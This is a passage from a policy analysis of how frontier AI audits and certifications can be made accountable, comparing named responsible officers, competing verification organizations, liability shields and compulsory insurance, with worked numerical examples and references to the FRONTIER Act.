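Khan answers for the company's decision, not for the quality of the evaluator's work. If the evaluator was careless, its lead partner should answer for that. A table like this also has no force by itself, and naming someone in it means little if that person cannot stop a release. The yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act would help, since the auditor would have to assess whether the developer had appointed senior staff to carry out its safety framework and given them the authority to do so.

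### Whether naming one person makes others relax

If Khan will take the blame, Cole and the outside evaluators may feel less need to be careful. The worked model of two checkers supports this worry, since 50% of faults pass when only one checker answers for the loss, compared with 44% when each answers for the full loss.

A partial penalty for the second checker hardly helps. If the lead answers for the whole loss and a subcontractor answers for an additional half, the lead works less because the subcontractor is working more, and 49% of faults still get through. A lead auditor's responsibility should therefore be in addition to everyone else's. The FRONTIER Act attempts this by giving subcontractors the same duties as the IVO for the parts they perform. People in the Berlin experiments also worked harder when someone would look at their individual results, which suggests that naming an owner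 for each check matters more than naming a single overall owner.

Personal responsibility may also discourage broad checks, because someone who expects to lose their job over a missed risk may prefer a narrow check that is easier to defend. The limits that Vinson & Elkins stated in its Enron letter protected the law firm more than they protected Enron's investors.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be able to widen their scope when they find something unexpected. Companies will resist this because it makes an audit's length and cost harder to predict. The accounting rule is a simpler safeguard, under which an auditor that cannot rely on another firm's work must fill the gap or change its opinion. It may not mention the gap and still approve everything.

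### Certificates that reduce liability

A certificate that helps a developer in court is valuable to the developer even if nobody believes it. Suppose it would save the developer $50 million in expected legal costs, and the developer's model has a 60% chance of approval from a strict certifier and a 90% chance from a lenient one. The strict certifier's review would be worth $30 million to the developer, and the lenient one's would be worth $45 million. The $15 million difference is at least 25 times the estimated cost of an AAL-1 audit, so the lenient certifier can charge more and still win the business.

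Brundage and colleagues warn that giving companies a broad liability shield in return for shallow audits would make almost everyone worse off. Credit ratings had a similar problem once the law limited some investors to highly rated securities. Brundage and colleagues think the case for a shield is strongest when a user deliberately misuses a model in a way that best practices could not have prevented.

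Connecticut's pilot limits the danger by giving certified companies only some help in court and by having the state approve the certifiers. But with up to five IVOs, a developer could still look for the most lenient one. The FRONTIER Act requires verification without offering developers immunity in exchange, which reduces the value of a lenient certificate. Such a certificate still has some value, because a strict IVO can recommend expensive changes and a developer can avoid them by hiring a different one.

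Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* would make verification compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for other harms, with legal clarity and access to insurance as rewards. It also says that a competitive market suits the voluntary part better. This is a notable concession from Fathom, which promotes independent verification organizations (IVOs), because competition between verifiers makes it possible to shop for a lenient one.

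### Insurers in place of verifiers

AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead of letting them hire their own verifiers. An insurer loses its own money if it underestimates a risk, while a verifier may lose only some reputation.

Suppose a policy would pay $1 billion after a disaster that has a 2% chance of happening each year. The insurer needs to charge at least $20 million a year to cover its expected losses. If it carelessly estimates the chance at 0.5% and charges $5 million, it will lose an average of $15 million a year. The developer still chooses and pays the insurer, but a lenient insurer loses money by undercharging its client.

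Compulsory insurance would also give insurers a veto, which AI evaluators lack. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* gives the example of oil tankers, which need liability cover to dock at nearly all major oil ports. When tankers carrying Iranian oil could not get cover, they could not unload, and Iran's exports fell sharply.

The argument is weakest for rare disasters. In the example, the careless insurer has an 82% chance of going ten years without a claim. It would look more efficient than its competitors throughout, and the managers who set the price might have left with their bonuses before a claim came.

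An insurer also cares only about the losses it covers. If the disaster would do $50 billion of harm and the insurer covers $1 billion of it, a precaution that cuts the yearly chance of disaster from 2% to 1.8% is worth $100 million a year to society but only $2 million to the insurer. The insurer has no reason to insist on the precaution if it costs $5 million. Raising the required cover would help until insurers ran out of capital.

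An insurer can quickly run out of capital when many policies produce claims at once. Suppose it sells 100 policies that each pay $100 million and have a 1% chance of a claim each year. If claims are independent, $500 million will cover them in more than 999 years out of 1,000. If all 100 customers use the same AI model and one fault affects them all, the insurer needs $10 billion. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports this concern about businesses that depend on a few models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In January, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, published forms that let them exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

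Insurers may also need the verifiers they are meant to replace. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supporting the FRONTIER Act argues that insurers currently have no trusted outside basis for assessing catastrophic AI risk. An insurer could hire its own verifier, which would then work for the party that pays if the verifier's assessment is wrong. But even an honest verifier may be unable to tell whether the chance of a disaster that has never happened is 2% or 0.02%, and the fair premium depends almost entirely on that number. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work best for ordinary risks from using AI systems, not for the fundamentally uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

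People in the insurance business disagree about how much insurance will reduce harm. An employee of an AI insurance company, writing for LawAI, asks whether insurers will spread good safety practices or merely use legal manoeuvres to protect their customers from liability.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to make AI companies share responsibility for one another's catastrophes when the losses are too large for any insurer. The companies might then set up a mutual insurance fund, as many large US law firms have done, and each would have a reason to watch the others. They understand the technology better than an outside insurer and could make access a condition of membership. But each would bear only part of the cost of its own carelessness, and a disaster large enough to need the fund could bankrupt several members at once.
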